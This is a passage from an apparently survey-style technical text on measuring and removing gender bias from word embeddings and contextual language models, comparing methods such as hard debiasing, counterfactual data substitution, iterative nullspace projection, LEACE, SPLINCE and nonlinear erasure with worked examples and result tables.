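J_G is the ordinary GloVe objective, which fits the vectors to co-occurrence counts. J_D rewards a large gap in the last coordinate between words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition. J_E penalises neutral words for leaning towards either gender in the remaining coordinates. To calculate it, the program averages the differences between paired words such as "waitress" and "waiter" in those coordinates, then sums the squared dot products of the neutral words' vectors with this average.

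In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the average projection of occupations onto the he-she line was 0.080 with GloVe, 0.052 with GN-GloVe and 0.019 with hard debiasing. GN-GloVe was better for distinguishing definitions from stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 440 questions asking which of four word pairs was most like he-she. The options included a definitional pair, such as waiter-waitress, and a stereotypical one, such as doctor-nurse. The definitional pair ranked first in 97.7% of the questions with GN-GloVe, compared with 80.2% with GloVe and 84.1% with hard debiasing.

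However, GN-GloVe's training had used 20 of the 22 definitional pairs. On the 40 questions with the other two pairs, GN-GloVe still scored highest, with 75% against 57.5% for GloVe and 25% for hard debiasing. Two pairs are little evidence of how well it handles new words.

### Indirect bias

Both methods target direct bias, in which a neutral word lies nearer to one gender's words. Bolukbasi and colleagues also describe indirect bias, in which neutral words lie near each other because they share a gender association. In their example, a line runs from "football" to "softball", and the five occupations nearest the softball end are pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Pitchers play softball, but receptionists have no obvious connection with it except that people associate both with women.

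To estimate how much of the similarity between two words w and v comes from gender, they remove the gender component from both, scale them back to length 1, and measure how much of the similarity disappears:

β(w, v) = (w · v − cosine of w and v without their gender components) / (w · v)

The β between "softball" and "receptionist" was 67%. For "softball" and other occupations, it was 38% with "homemaker", 35% with "waitress" and −1% with "pitcher", which means that removing gender very slightly raised the similarity between "pitcher" and "softball". At the "football" end of the line, β with "football" was 42% for "maestro" and 2% for "footballer". After hard debiasing, the occupations nearest "softball" were pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator.

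This looks like a clear improvement, though bookkeeper was still on the list. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of such a similarity is truly due to gender, so there is no standard for checking β. β also measures only what lies along g. A second invented space, with coordinates for service work, physical activity and gender (female is again positive), shows how much that can miss.

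| Word | Original vector | After neutralising |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | (0.800, 0, 0.600) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Nurse | (0.768, 0.224, 0.600) | (0.96, 0.28, 0) |
| Softball | (0.120, 0.791, 0.600) | (0.15, 0.99, 0) |
| Footballer | (0, 0.800, −0.600) | (0, 1, 0) |

Removing the gender direction lowers the cosine between "receptionist" and "softball" from 0.456 to 0.15. So β, which measures the share of their similarity due to gender, is 67%, as in the real embedding. "Receptionist" and "nurse" also share service work, and their cosine only falls from 0.97 to 0.96, giving a β of less than 2%.

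The projection does not change the service-work coordinate, because nobody labelled that coordinate as gender. If most words with a high service-work coordinate are stereotypically female, as in many real texts, it still indicates a word's former gender association.

In real embeddings, most similarities change even less. Removing the gender direction from two vectors of length 1 subtracts the product of their gender components from their dot product. Occupations in the Google News embedding had an average gender component of 0.08, so if two occupations with that component lean toward the same gender, their dot product falls by only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 before rescaling.

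### Recovering gender after debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender information survives debiasing by comparing the hard-debiased Google News embedding and GN-GloVe with an ordinary version of each. They first excluded the words that each method's developers had listed as gendered by definition. They defined each remaining word's "original bias" as its projection onto the he-she direction in the ordinary version.

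One test used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the 500 most male-leaning and the 500 most female-leaning words into two clusters without any information about gender. Another trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words to predict which way each had leaned, then tested it on the other 4,000. The classifier could draw curved boundaries, so it could use patterns that no single direction captures. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy in both tests.

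They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this number with the word's own original bias.

| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers original gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
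| Correlation with male neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with male neighbours, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEAT comparisons, using first names to represent gender because the debiasing methods handle words such as "girl" and "brother" well. Men's names were still associated with careers, maths and science, and women's names with family and the arts, at the 5% significance level in both embeddings. The weakest result, for science and arts after hard debiasing, had a p-value of 0.047.

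Gonen and Goldberg conclude in "Lipstick on a Pig" (2019) that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. They are less worried about stereotyped analogies, which they call "party tricks", than about systems that learn from biased examples. A program that screens résumés could learn to favour words associated with men without ever using "he" or "she", and their classifier shows that enough gender information remains for this after the gender direction is removed.

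The tests are strong evidence that gender can still be recovered after projection, but weaker evidence that everything recovered is stereotype. They used the words in the vocabulary that leaned most strongly female or male. The most female-leaning included "mums" and "breastfeeding", whose link to women is largely a matter of definition, although the filtering was meant to exclude such words. The most male-leaning included "rookie" and "training camp", which probably cluster because both occur in sports reports.

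George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, object that nobody knows how scattered the words should be. A word's stereotype often follows from its meaning, so some stereotypes can always be guessed from an embedding that represents meanings well. It is therefore not obvious that the target for classifier accuracy should be 50%.

### What the debiasing theorem guarantees

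Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that projection makes every word outside a chosen set of word pairs, such as man-woman, unbiased with respect to all of those pairs. They call a word unbiased with respect to man-woman if the table of co-occurrence statistics behind the embedding has the same entry for the word with "man" as for the word with "woman".

The proof is short. Let x and y be the two words of a pair, and let w′ be a word's vector after projection. The projection removes everything along x − y, so

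w′ · x = w′ · y

If each context vector is its word vector times a constant λ, as in the formula for the she-he difference, multiplying both sides by λ gives

w′ · (context vector of x) = w′ · (context vector of y)

These two dot products are the table entries that the new vectors imply for the word with x and with y, so the entries are equal.

The theorem assumes that the original vectors reproduce the table exactly and that the context vectors are proportional to the word vectors. The vectors must also keep their original lengths, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues scale theirs to length 1. Finally, the projection must remove the whole space spanned by the pairs' differences, not just a single principal component. For ten pairs, that space can have up to ten dimensions.

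Even if all these conditions hold, the theorem doesn't contradict Gonen and Goldberg. It covers the entries for "nurse" with "she" and "he", while Gonen and Goldberg's tests depend on how "nurse" relates to "receptionist" and thousands of other words. In the invented space with four words, each word's dot products with (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) are equal after neutralising, as the theorem implies, yet "nurse" and "receptionist" are still almost parallel. Ethayarajh and colleagues also note that when projection is based on man-woman, there is no guarantee for gendered pairs outside the chosen set, such as policeman-policewoman, because the two differences may not be parallel. They suggest this may be why clustering still works.

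In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) tried removing more than one dimension from GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors. The first principal component accounted for about 48% of the variation among their gender pairs, and the first ten accounted for more than 93%. Removing the first brought direct bias almost to zero, as expected, because direct bias is a projection onto the gender direction. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as more components were removed.

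The words also moved further from their original positions and kept fewer of their nearest neighbours. Kresin and colleagues call this a loss of meaning, but any successful debiasing has to move the vectors, and the lost neighbours could include stereotyped ones. The results still show that using extra components is an unreliable way to reduce the associations that WEAT measures.

### Swapping gendered words in the text

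Another approach is to change the text before training, so that stereotyped words don't acquire gendered neighbours. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of the text with gendered words swapped. For example, if the text contains "The woman cleaned the kitchen", the copy contains "The man cleaned the kitchen". The method doesn't swap a gendered word that refers to someone the text names, so "Queen Elizabeth" doesn't become "King Elizabeth".

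Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) noticed in *It's All in the Name* that this exception can strengthen a stereotype. If a text says that Tom is a powerful executive and then calls him "he", both copies contain the same sentence, so "he" occurs near "executive" twice as often as before. Duplicating the text also distorts its statistics, because nearly every word then occurs an even number of times.

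Counterfactual data substitution swaps the gendered words in each document with a probability of one half, without making a copy. It also swaps first names, using 2,500 pairs of male and female names. US records were used to match names that were about equally common and equally specific to one gender. Both men and women are called "Taylor", so replacing it with "John" would often leave the gender unchanged. Name-recognition software keeps the program from swapping "rose" and "mark" when they are ordinary words.

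They trained word2vec on Wikipedia and on Gigaword, a collection of news text, and adapted Gonen and Goldberg's tests. Substitution with names lowered the score for how well the clusters matched gender by 39% on Wikipedia and 58% on Gigaword. Hard debiasing with the same names as extra pairs to equalise lowered it by only 1% and 11%, so the longer list of names doesn't explain the difference. A classifier could still recover the gender of 88.9% of the biased words on Wikipedia.

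The method was less thorough at removing direct bias. On Gigaword, the WEAT effect size fell from 1.32 to −0.19 for maths and arts, but only from 1.74 to 1.45 for careers and family. Hard debiasing generally did slightly better on these tests.

Substitution requires the original text and retraining, and it depends on lists of gendered word pairs. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that words such as "breastfeed" and "uterus" have no counterpart, that swapping "manager" with "manageress" could make "manager" seem male again after it has become neutral, and that a list of pairs ignores non-binary people.

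### Correcting the counts for indirect stereotypes

Balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" in a text doesn't remove stereotypes that link two neutral words. In George and colleagues' example, people call male engineers handsome more often than female ones, and most engineers in the text are men. "Handsome" and "engineer" therefore often occur together, and swapping pronouns doesn't change how often they do.

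Their method, Biased Indirect Relationship Modification (BIRM), adjusts the co-occurrence counts instead. Suppose writers call an engineer handsome three times as often when the engineer is a man, and mention male engineers twice as often as female ones. If p is the rate for women, the overall rate is

(2/3) × 3p + (1/3) × p = (7/3)p

With equal numbers of men and women it would be

(1/2) × 3p + (1/2) × p = 2p

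BIRM would therefore multiply the count for "handsome" and "engineer" by 2 / (7/3) = 6/7. Text rarely gives a person's gender so directly, so BIRM estimates it from how strongly the surrounding words lean male or female. Its general formula uses the proportions of male and female contexts in the whole corpus, which may not be equal.

George and colleagues trained GloVe ten times with each method on a corpus of web pages. For the indirect tests, they replaced male and female words with stereotyped adjectives such as "courageous" and "sentimental". The table gives median WEAT effect sizes.

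| Test | Original GloVe | Substitution | BIRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and arts, male and female words | 0.901 | −0.734 | 0.200 |
| Occupations, stereotyped adjectives | 1.140 | 1.029 | 0.810 |
| Maths and arts, stereotyped adjectives | 1.306 | 1.382 | 1.137 |
| Science and arts, stereotyped adjectives | 1.289 | 1.346 | 1.152 |

Substitution overcorrected on the direct test and had little effect on the indirect ones. BIRM reduced all the indirect associations, but most of each remained, and results from single training runs overlapped with those of ordinary GloVe. George and colleagues call their results "modest but suggestive", which seems fair.

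Adversarial debiasing trains the embedding against a second network that tries to predict each word's gender projection. In *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, Kenna (2021) reports that this method lowered the match between clusters and gender to 66%, compared with 88.9% for debiasing by projection. But the only training text was the story *Metamorphosis*, with a vocabulary of 1,312 words, so the result is weak evidence about embeddings of normal size.

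### Gender information worth keeping

Removing gender completely could also discard useful information. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of "engineer" and "car", which both lean male but are also related because engineers design cars. A method that separated the two words to hide their shared gender association would lose that connection. Zhao and colleagues write that gender information is essential in fields such as medicine and social science. Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that a gender association may sometimes be a useful statistic, but recommend erring on the side of neutrality because of the risk of amplifying stereotypes.

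Hard debiasing damages some of the definitional associations it is meant to protect. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested analogies that any embedding should get right, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On Gigaword, the error rate was 9.3% with the original vectors and 27.1% with the best version of hard debiasing. Swapping words in the text lowered the error rate slightly.

In *OSCaR*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) measured the loss with a program that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the program gave a probability of 97% that "a matriarch sold a watch" implies "a woman sold a watch". After they removed the he-she direction from every word's vector, the probability fell to 16%.

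Their alternative, also called OSCaR, rotates vectors instead of deleting anything from them. The rotation takes place within the plane that contains the gender direction and a direction for occupations, and it leaves the two directions at right angles. One direction stays fixed, so words close to it hardly move, while words close to the other direction rotate with it. The parts of vectors outside the plane stay the same. The table shows how often the program judged three kinds of sentence pair correctly. In the last kind, such as "the doctor bought a bagel" and "the woman bought a bagel", the first sentence neither implies nor rules out the second.

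| GloVe vectors | Same gender (implies) | Opposite gender (rules out) | Occupation and gender (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.7% | 88.8% | 29.6% |
| He-she direction removed from all words | 86.5% | 71.3% | 39.7% |
| Hard debiasing | 89.1% | 75.2% | 32.7% |
| OSCaR | 91.1% | 75.9% | 41.4% |

OSCaR has the best balance of the three methods, but its lead is small in places, and the program still classified most of the occupation sentences wrongly. A method that repeats the projection many times reached 53.9% on those sentences but removed more valid information (it scored 79.3% and 63.4% in the other two columns).

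Changing the input vectors doesn't always cause this loss. Dev and colleagues changed those of RoBERTa, a contextual model related to BERT, and then trained the whole model on the task. Its accuracy on the first two kinds of sentence stayed above 96% with every method, probably because the later layers and the additional training made up for what the input vectors had lost.

A patient's sex can affect both the disease and its treatment. In *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024) trained a small BERT model on reports of clinical trials and used its vectors to predict how long patients would stay in hospital and whether they would return to intensive care. Both predictions got worse after the researchers used repeated projections to remove gender from the vectors. The length-of-stay predictions were then worse than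 those from a BERT model with no medical training.

Agmon and colleagues take this as evidence that gender is valuable clinical information. They also say the projections may have damaged other medical information in the vectors, which is plausible because the prediction models received patients' demographic details separately.

Their own method keeps gender and addresses a different source of bias, the shortage of women in older trials. It trains the model to give older reports vectors similar to those of newer ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this raised the accuracy of the intensive care predictions from 0.62 to 0.64 for women and from 0.64 to 0.66 for men.

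## Erasing gender from contextual embeddings

BERT and other contextual models compute a new vector for a word in every sentence, so there is no fixed list of word vectors to correct. Hard debiasing removes the gender that people associate with a word, while much of the work on contextual vectors tries to remove the gender of the person a text describes. Some researchers apply one formula to every vector the model produces, without changing the model. Others train the model further so that its vectors and predictions change.

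### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, which learns the directions to remove from labelled examples instead of taking them from word pairs such as she-he. For two genders, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender. The classifier learns a vector of weights w and decides by whether w · x plus a constant is above or below zero.
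2. Subtract every vector's component along w, as neutralising does with the gender direction. The classifier now gives the same answer for everyone.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender.

The repetition is necessary because several directions can each carry part of the information. For example, one direction might separate pronouns by gender, and another might separate first names.

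Ravfogel and colleagues first tested the method on static GloVe vectors, using 7,500 words that leaned male, 7,500 that leaned female and 7,500 neutral ones. Before the edit, a linear classifier separated the male and female words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than guessing. But a small neural network still recovered the gender of 85.0% of the words. This means that much of the gender information Gonen and Goldberg had found after hard debiasing also remained after this method.

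Each round also removes at least one dimension, along with any other information it represented. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared the 35 rounds with a single projection that removes the direction between the average male and average female vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours, but the 35 rounds gave better WEAT scores. Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubt that the better scores reflect the removal of subtler bias, partly because most of the effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer recover gender.

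### LEACE: making the averages equal

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can learn nothing about gender from a set of vectors if and only if the average vector is the same for women and men. One projection can be enough because it can make those averages equal.

A linear classifier gives each vector x the score b + w · x, so a group's average score is b + w · (the group's average vector). If women and men have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, whatever w is. Classifiers learn by minimising a loss, such as log loss, that penalises confident mistakes. For any convex loss, a group's average loss is at least as high as the loss at its average score. Replacing everyone's score with the common average therefore can't increase the loss, so a classifier that ignores the vectors does at least as well as any other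 linear one. Conversely, if the average vectors differ, a classifier can lower its log loss by giving some weight to the direction in which they differ.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance they move:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W whitens the vectors, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened vectors are correlated with gender. With two genders there is only one such direction, and the formula simplifies to

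r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the women's average minus the men's and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors (assuming it has an inverse). Every vector moves along δ, but how far it moves depends on all of its coordinates.

In an invented example, the second coordinate separates doctors (1) from lawyers (−1), and the first mixes profession with gender. The women average (1, 0) and the men average (−1, 0), so the difference δ is (2, 0). Plain projection sets the first coordinate to zero. LEACE replaces it with the best linear prediction from the second coordinate, which here equals the second coordinate.

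| Person | Original | Plain projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female doctor | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Female lawyer | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Male doctor | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Male lawyer | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Both edits make women and men indistinguishable, but the average squared change is 2 for plain projection and 1 for LEACE. LEACE also keeps the full difference between the average doctor and the average lawyer, (2, 2), while plain projection shrinks it to (0, 2).

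LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than iterative projection. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, it removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by guessing.

### What equal averages leave behind

Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, with half the women at −1, half at +1 and all the men at 0. The women's and men's averages are both 0, so LEACE would change nothing, and logistic regression (a linear classifier trained with log loss) would give everyone the same probability of being a woman. But a neural network can easily learn to identify the women by their distance from 0.

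A linear rule can still predict gender better than chance here. If the groups are equally large, classifying everyone above 0.5 as a woman is correct for all the men and half the women, an accuracy of 75%. The theorem rules out a lower loss than a constant prediction gives, but it doesn't limit every threshold to 50% accuracy. A classifier trained to minimise that loss won't find this rule.

The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, and they could rebuild information that an edit has removed from an earlier layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore also applied LEACE to every layer in turn, recalculating the formula each time because an edit to one layer changes the input of the next. They tested this on parts of speech, not gender. The prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it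 at 0.69. A model needs grammar to predict text, so erasing gender should raise the loss less, but this experiment doesn't measure how much less.

### Predicting professions from biographies

The standard test for these methods uses Bias in Bios (De-Arteaga et al., 2019), a dataset of short biographies from the web, each labelled with one of 28 occupations and with the person's gender, recorded as male or female. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses a version with 399,423 biographies, about 98% of the original. A model turns each biography into a vector, from which one classifier predicts the occupation and another predicts the gender. A method works well if the occupation classifier stays accurate while the gender classifier does no better than guessing.

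Researchers also check whether the occupation classifier works equally well for women and men. If it correctly labels 80% of the female nurses and 65% of the male ones, the gap for nurses is 0.15. To summarise the gaps across all occupations, they square them, average the squares and take the square root.

After Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's vectors, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance. Accuracy on occupations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. These figures seem to come from an occupation classifier trained before the edit, because they then report retraining it on the edited vectors. Retraining raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158. Most of the reduction in the gap therefore disappeared after retraining, even though the vectors contained no linear trace of gender overall.

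### SPLINCE: keeping what a task needs

LEACE makes the smallest change regardless of what the vectors are used for. Gender and profession are unrelated among the four invented people, so LEACE leaves the difference between doctors and lawyers unchanged. When the two are related, removing the gender direction usually also removes some information about profession.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second condition. Its method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version), makes the average vectors for women and men equal and also keeps the vectors' covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. If the task is to recognise professors, the difference between the average vectors for professors and non-professors stays the same. SPLINCE changes the vectors less than any other linear edit that meets both conditions. No linear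 edit can meet both if the gender difference and the task difference point in the same direction.

The extra condition often makes no difference. Holsteg and colleagues prove that SPLINCE and LEACE give the same predictions if a linear classifier is retrained on the edited vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The predictions can differ with such a penalty, or when the rest of the model stays frozen, as it usually does in a large language model.

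For the biographies, Holsteg and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors and varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being male in the training data. They then tested the classifiers on data without that correlation. As the correlation in the training data grew stronger, SPLINCE kept more accuracy than LEACE, both overall and for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy, though the paper shows this only in a plot.

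They also edited the last layer of three Llama models and measured how much more likely "he" was than "she" after prompts about a profession. Each profession had a stereotype score, which was high for "plumber", and a factual gender score, which was high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" rise when a score goes up by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

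| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLINCE | Factual: original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the stereotype effect and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect in every model, but it did not quite preserve the effect in the two Llama 2 models, where it exceeded the original by more than half. Holsteg and colleagues add that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers and can distort the vectors, because it prioritizes the task over keeping the change small.

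### Nonlinear erasure

To defeat a neural network, it is not enough to make the averages equal. The whole distribution of vectors has to be the same for women and men. Saillenfest and Lemberger measure the remaining difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which in its squared form is

average similarity between women + average similarity between men − 2 × average similarity between a woman and a man

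The similarity of two vectors at distance t can be measured as e^(−t²/2), which is 1 if they are identical and shrinks towards zero with distance. Suppose half the women are at −1, half are at +1, and all the men are at 0. Two women drawn at random are equally likely to be at the same point (similarity 1) or two units apart (0.14), so their average similarity is 0.57. Two men always have a similarity of 1, and a woman and a man always have a similarity of 0.61. Adding the averages within each group and subtracting twice the average between groups gives 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35, so the measure detects a difference between the groups even though both have an average position of 0.

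Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a projection that brings this number close to zero. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Running LEACE first improved the results, because the search alone had trouble with strong linear signals.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) uses an autoencoder. One network, the encoder, turns a vector x into a new vector z. A second, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from z and the person's gender. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and any statistical dependence between z and gender. Since the decoder gets the gender separately, z needs to contain everything in x except gender.

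Simai and colleagues prove that if the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly and z is fully independent of gender, then no classifier can recover gender from z, and z retains all the other information. The proof assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of gender to begin with. Biographies violate this assumption, because some occupations have many more women than others. The proof also describes an ideal that training may not reach. In a simulation, small violations of independence caused only slight damage.

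The table compares the methods on BERT's vectors for the biographies, using classifiers trained after the vectors were edited. The autoencoder's figures are approximate and come from Simai and colleagues. The other figures come from Saillenfest and Lemberger. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear methods.

| Method | Gender recovered | Occupation correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
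| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Autoencoder | 56% | 74% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

At about the same level of gender recovery, the earlier methods lowered accuracy on occupations by more than 20 percentage points, while the autoencoder lowered it by about 6. Simai and colleagues also ran Obliviator, another recent nonlinear method. At 56% gender recovery, its accuracy on occupations was only 56%, or 61% when it could use the occupation labels. On vectors from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the autoencoder kept 81% accuracy on occupations but erased gender less completely, with 63% gender recovery.

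LEOPARD was less successful with dialect. On tweets in African American English and Standard American English, it lowered recovery of the dialect from 88.0% to 57.2%, but also lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM both did better, with 53.7% dialect recovery and 73.9% sentiment accuracy.

Near-complete erasure did not give equal treatment either. With 50 dimensions kept, the gap between women and men on occupations fell from 0.156 to 0.082.

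### Gender that leaks within a profession

Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender can be unrecoverable across a whole dataset but still recoverable within one group, such as nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) proved that this is unavoidable for useful vectors whenever gender and profession are associated.

Suppose a dataset has 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and 100 engineers, 90 of them men. Each person's one-dimensional vector is 1 for a nurse and 0 for an engineer. It contains no information about gender beyond what the profession reveals, but the women average 0.9 and the men 0.1. An eraser can make the averages equal without moving the women by adding 0.8 to every man's value.

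| Profession | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 90 people at 1 | 10 people at 1.8 |
| Engineers | 10 people at 0 | 90 people at 0.8 |

Both genders now average 0.9, so the edit passes the test for linear erasure. But if you know that a person is a nurse, you can now determine their gender exactly from the vector, which was impossible before the edit. The professions are also harder to separate, because the typical engineer is now at 0.8 and the typical nurse at 1.

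Real erasers don't have to shift the vectors in exactly this way, but He and colleagues show that they can't avoid the problem. If the averages for women and men are equal and the averages for the two professions still differ, a linear difference between women and men must remain within at least one profession. SPLINCE preserves the difference between professions by design, so it always leaves a gender difference of this kind. Nonlinear methods have the same problem. If vectors are fully independent of gender but still carry information about an associated profession, they must depend on gender within professions. This may be why the gap came back when Belrose and colleagues retrained their occupation classifier.

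He and colleagues tested images, not text. Their main dataset has 19,237 chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. About 88% of the patients with a tube also had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. The table gives the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. TC-LEACE, their variant of LEACE, equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead of across the whole dataset.

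| What the classifier detects | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, within a diagnosis, linear classifier only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, a linear classifier detected chest tubes no better than chance, scoring exactly 0.5 on the data that LEACE had been fitted to, so anyone relying on the usual check would have judged the vectors safe. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tubes were still easy to detect. Most of that leak was nonlinear, which LEACE isn't designed to remove. The linear classifier's score of 0.606 within a diagnosis is closer to the leak that the proof predicts, although some of it comes from applying LEACE to patients it had not been fitted to.

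Among images with the same diagnosis, TC-LEACE leaked about as much information about the tube as LEACE did, and it did much less damage to the linear detection of collapsed lungs. However, it left in the vectors any information about the tube that can be inferred from the diagnosis itself. On 85 pairs of mostly weakly associated attributes in photographs of faces, its advantage over LEACE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

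The right choice depends on which people are being compared. A recruiter who ranks nurses compares them with each other, so if the embeddings still reveal gender within that profession, it can affect the ranking even when gender is no longer detectable across the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for their own method, which is to train each round's gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

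### Retraining the model

Retraining changes the model's weights, so its vectors don't need editing afterwards. Bartl and colleagues (2020) weakened BERT's associations between professions and gender by training it further on text with swapped gender words, as counterfactual data substitution does for static embeddings. Ahn and Oh (2021) studied ethnic bias in BERT models for different languages and found that it varied with each language's social context. Switching to a multilingual BERT reduced the bias for languages with plenty of text, but aligning the model's vectors with those of a less biased English model worked better for others, such as Korean and Turkish. To stop a BERT hate speech detector from flagging tweets in African American English too often, Mozafari and colleagues (2020) reweighted its training examples so that phrases closely tied to one label counted for less.

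In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of gender swapping. They took about 3,200 news sentences that contained "he" or "she" and one of 60 occupations, added a gender-swapped copy of each, and trained BERT on the combined set for 200 passes. To measure bias, they hid the pronoun in 51 sentences, such as one about someone who dreams of being a good engineer. For each occupation, they averaged the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of BERT's probability for "he" to its probability for "she". They then averaged the absolute values of these results across all occupations.

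Retraining for "he" and "she" lowered the smaller BERT model's score from 1.27 to 0.08. One pronoun was typically 2.4 times as likely as the other before retraining and 1.06 times as likely afterwards. A separate run for "his" and "her" lowered the score from 2.51 to 0.36. Accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative hardly changed in the he-she run, rising from 92.3% to 92.4%.

These results are probably too favourable. The same 60 occupations appear in the training sentences and in the test, so the scores don't show whether the model also became neutral about other occupations. The scores also measure only the model's predictions, and a classifier might still recover gender from its vectors. Film reviews are a weak check for damage to the model, since judging them seldom depends on anyone's gender.

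In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) add an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to large language models and train only those weights. They start with a collection of 3,953 stereotypes, such as that women lack technical competence, each paired with a fair counterpart. During training, the model processes a task with and without a stereotype added to the prompt, and the adapter learns to make the next-word probabilities the same in both cases. A second objective pulls the probabilities towards those that the fair counterpart produces. In use, the adapter switches on only if the input is similar enough to a stereotype in the collection.

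Lan and colleagues tested three models on the gender questions of three benchmarks. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, so the ideal is 50%. BBQ contains questions that the text doesn't answer and measures whether the model's errors follow stereotypes, with an ideal score of zero. They also used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to check general ability.

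| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | BBQ | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 59.06 → 55.63 | 67.45 → 64.39 | −1.59 → −0.46 | 80.89 → 81.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.50 → 56.25 | 67.54 → 67.02 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 79.61 → 79.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.44 → 59.38 | 70.68 → 68.06 | 1.55 → 0.71 | 84.15 → 80.94 |

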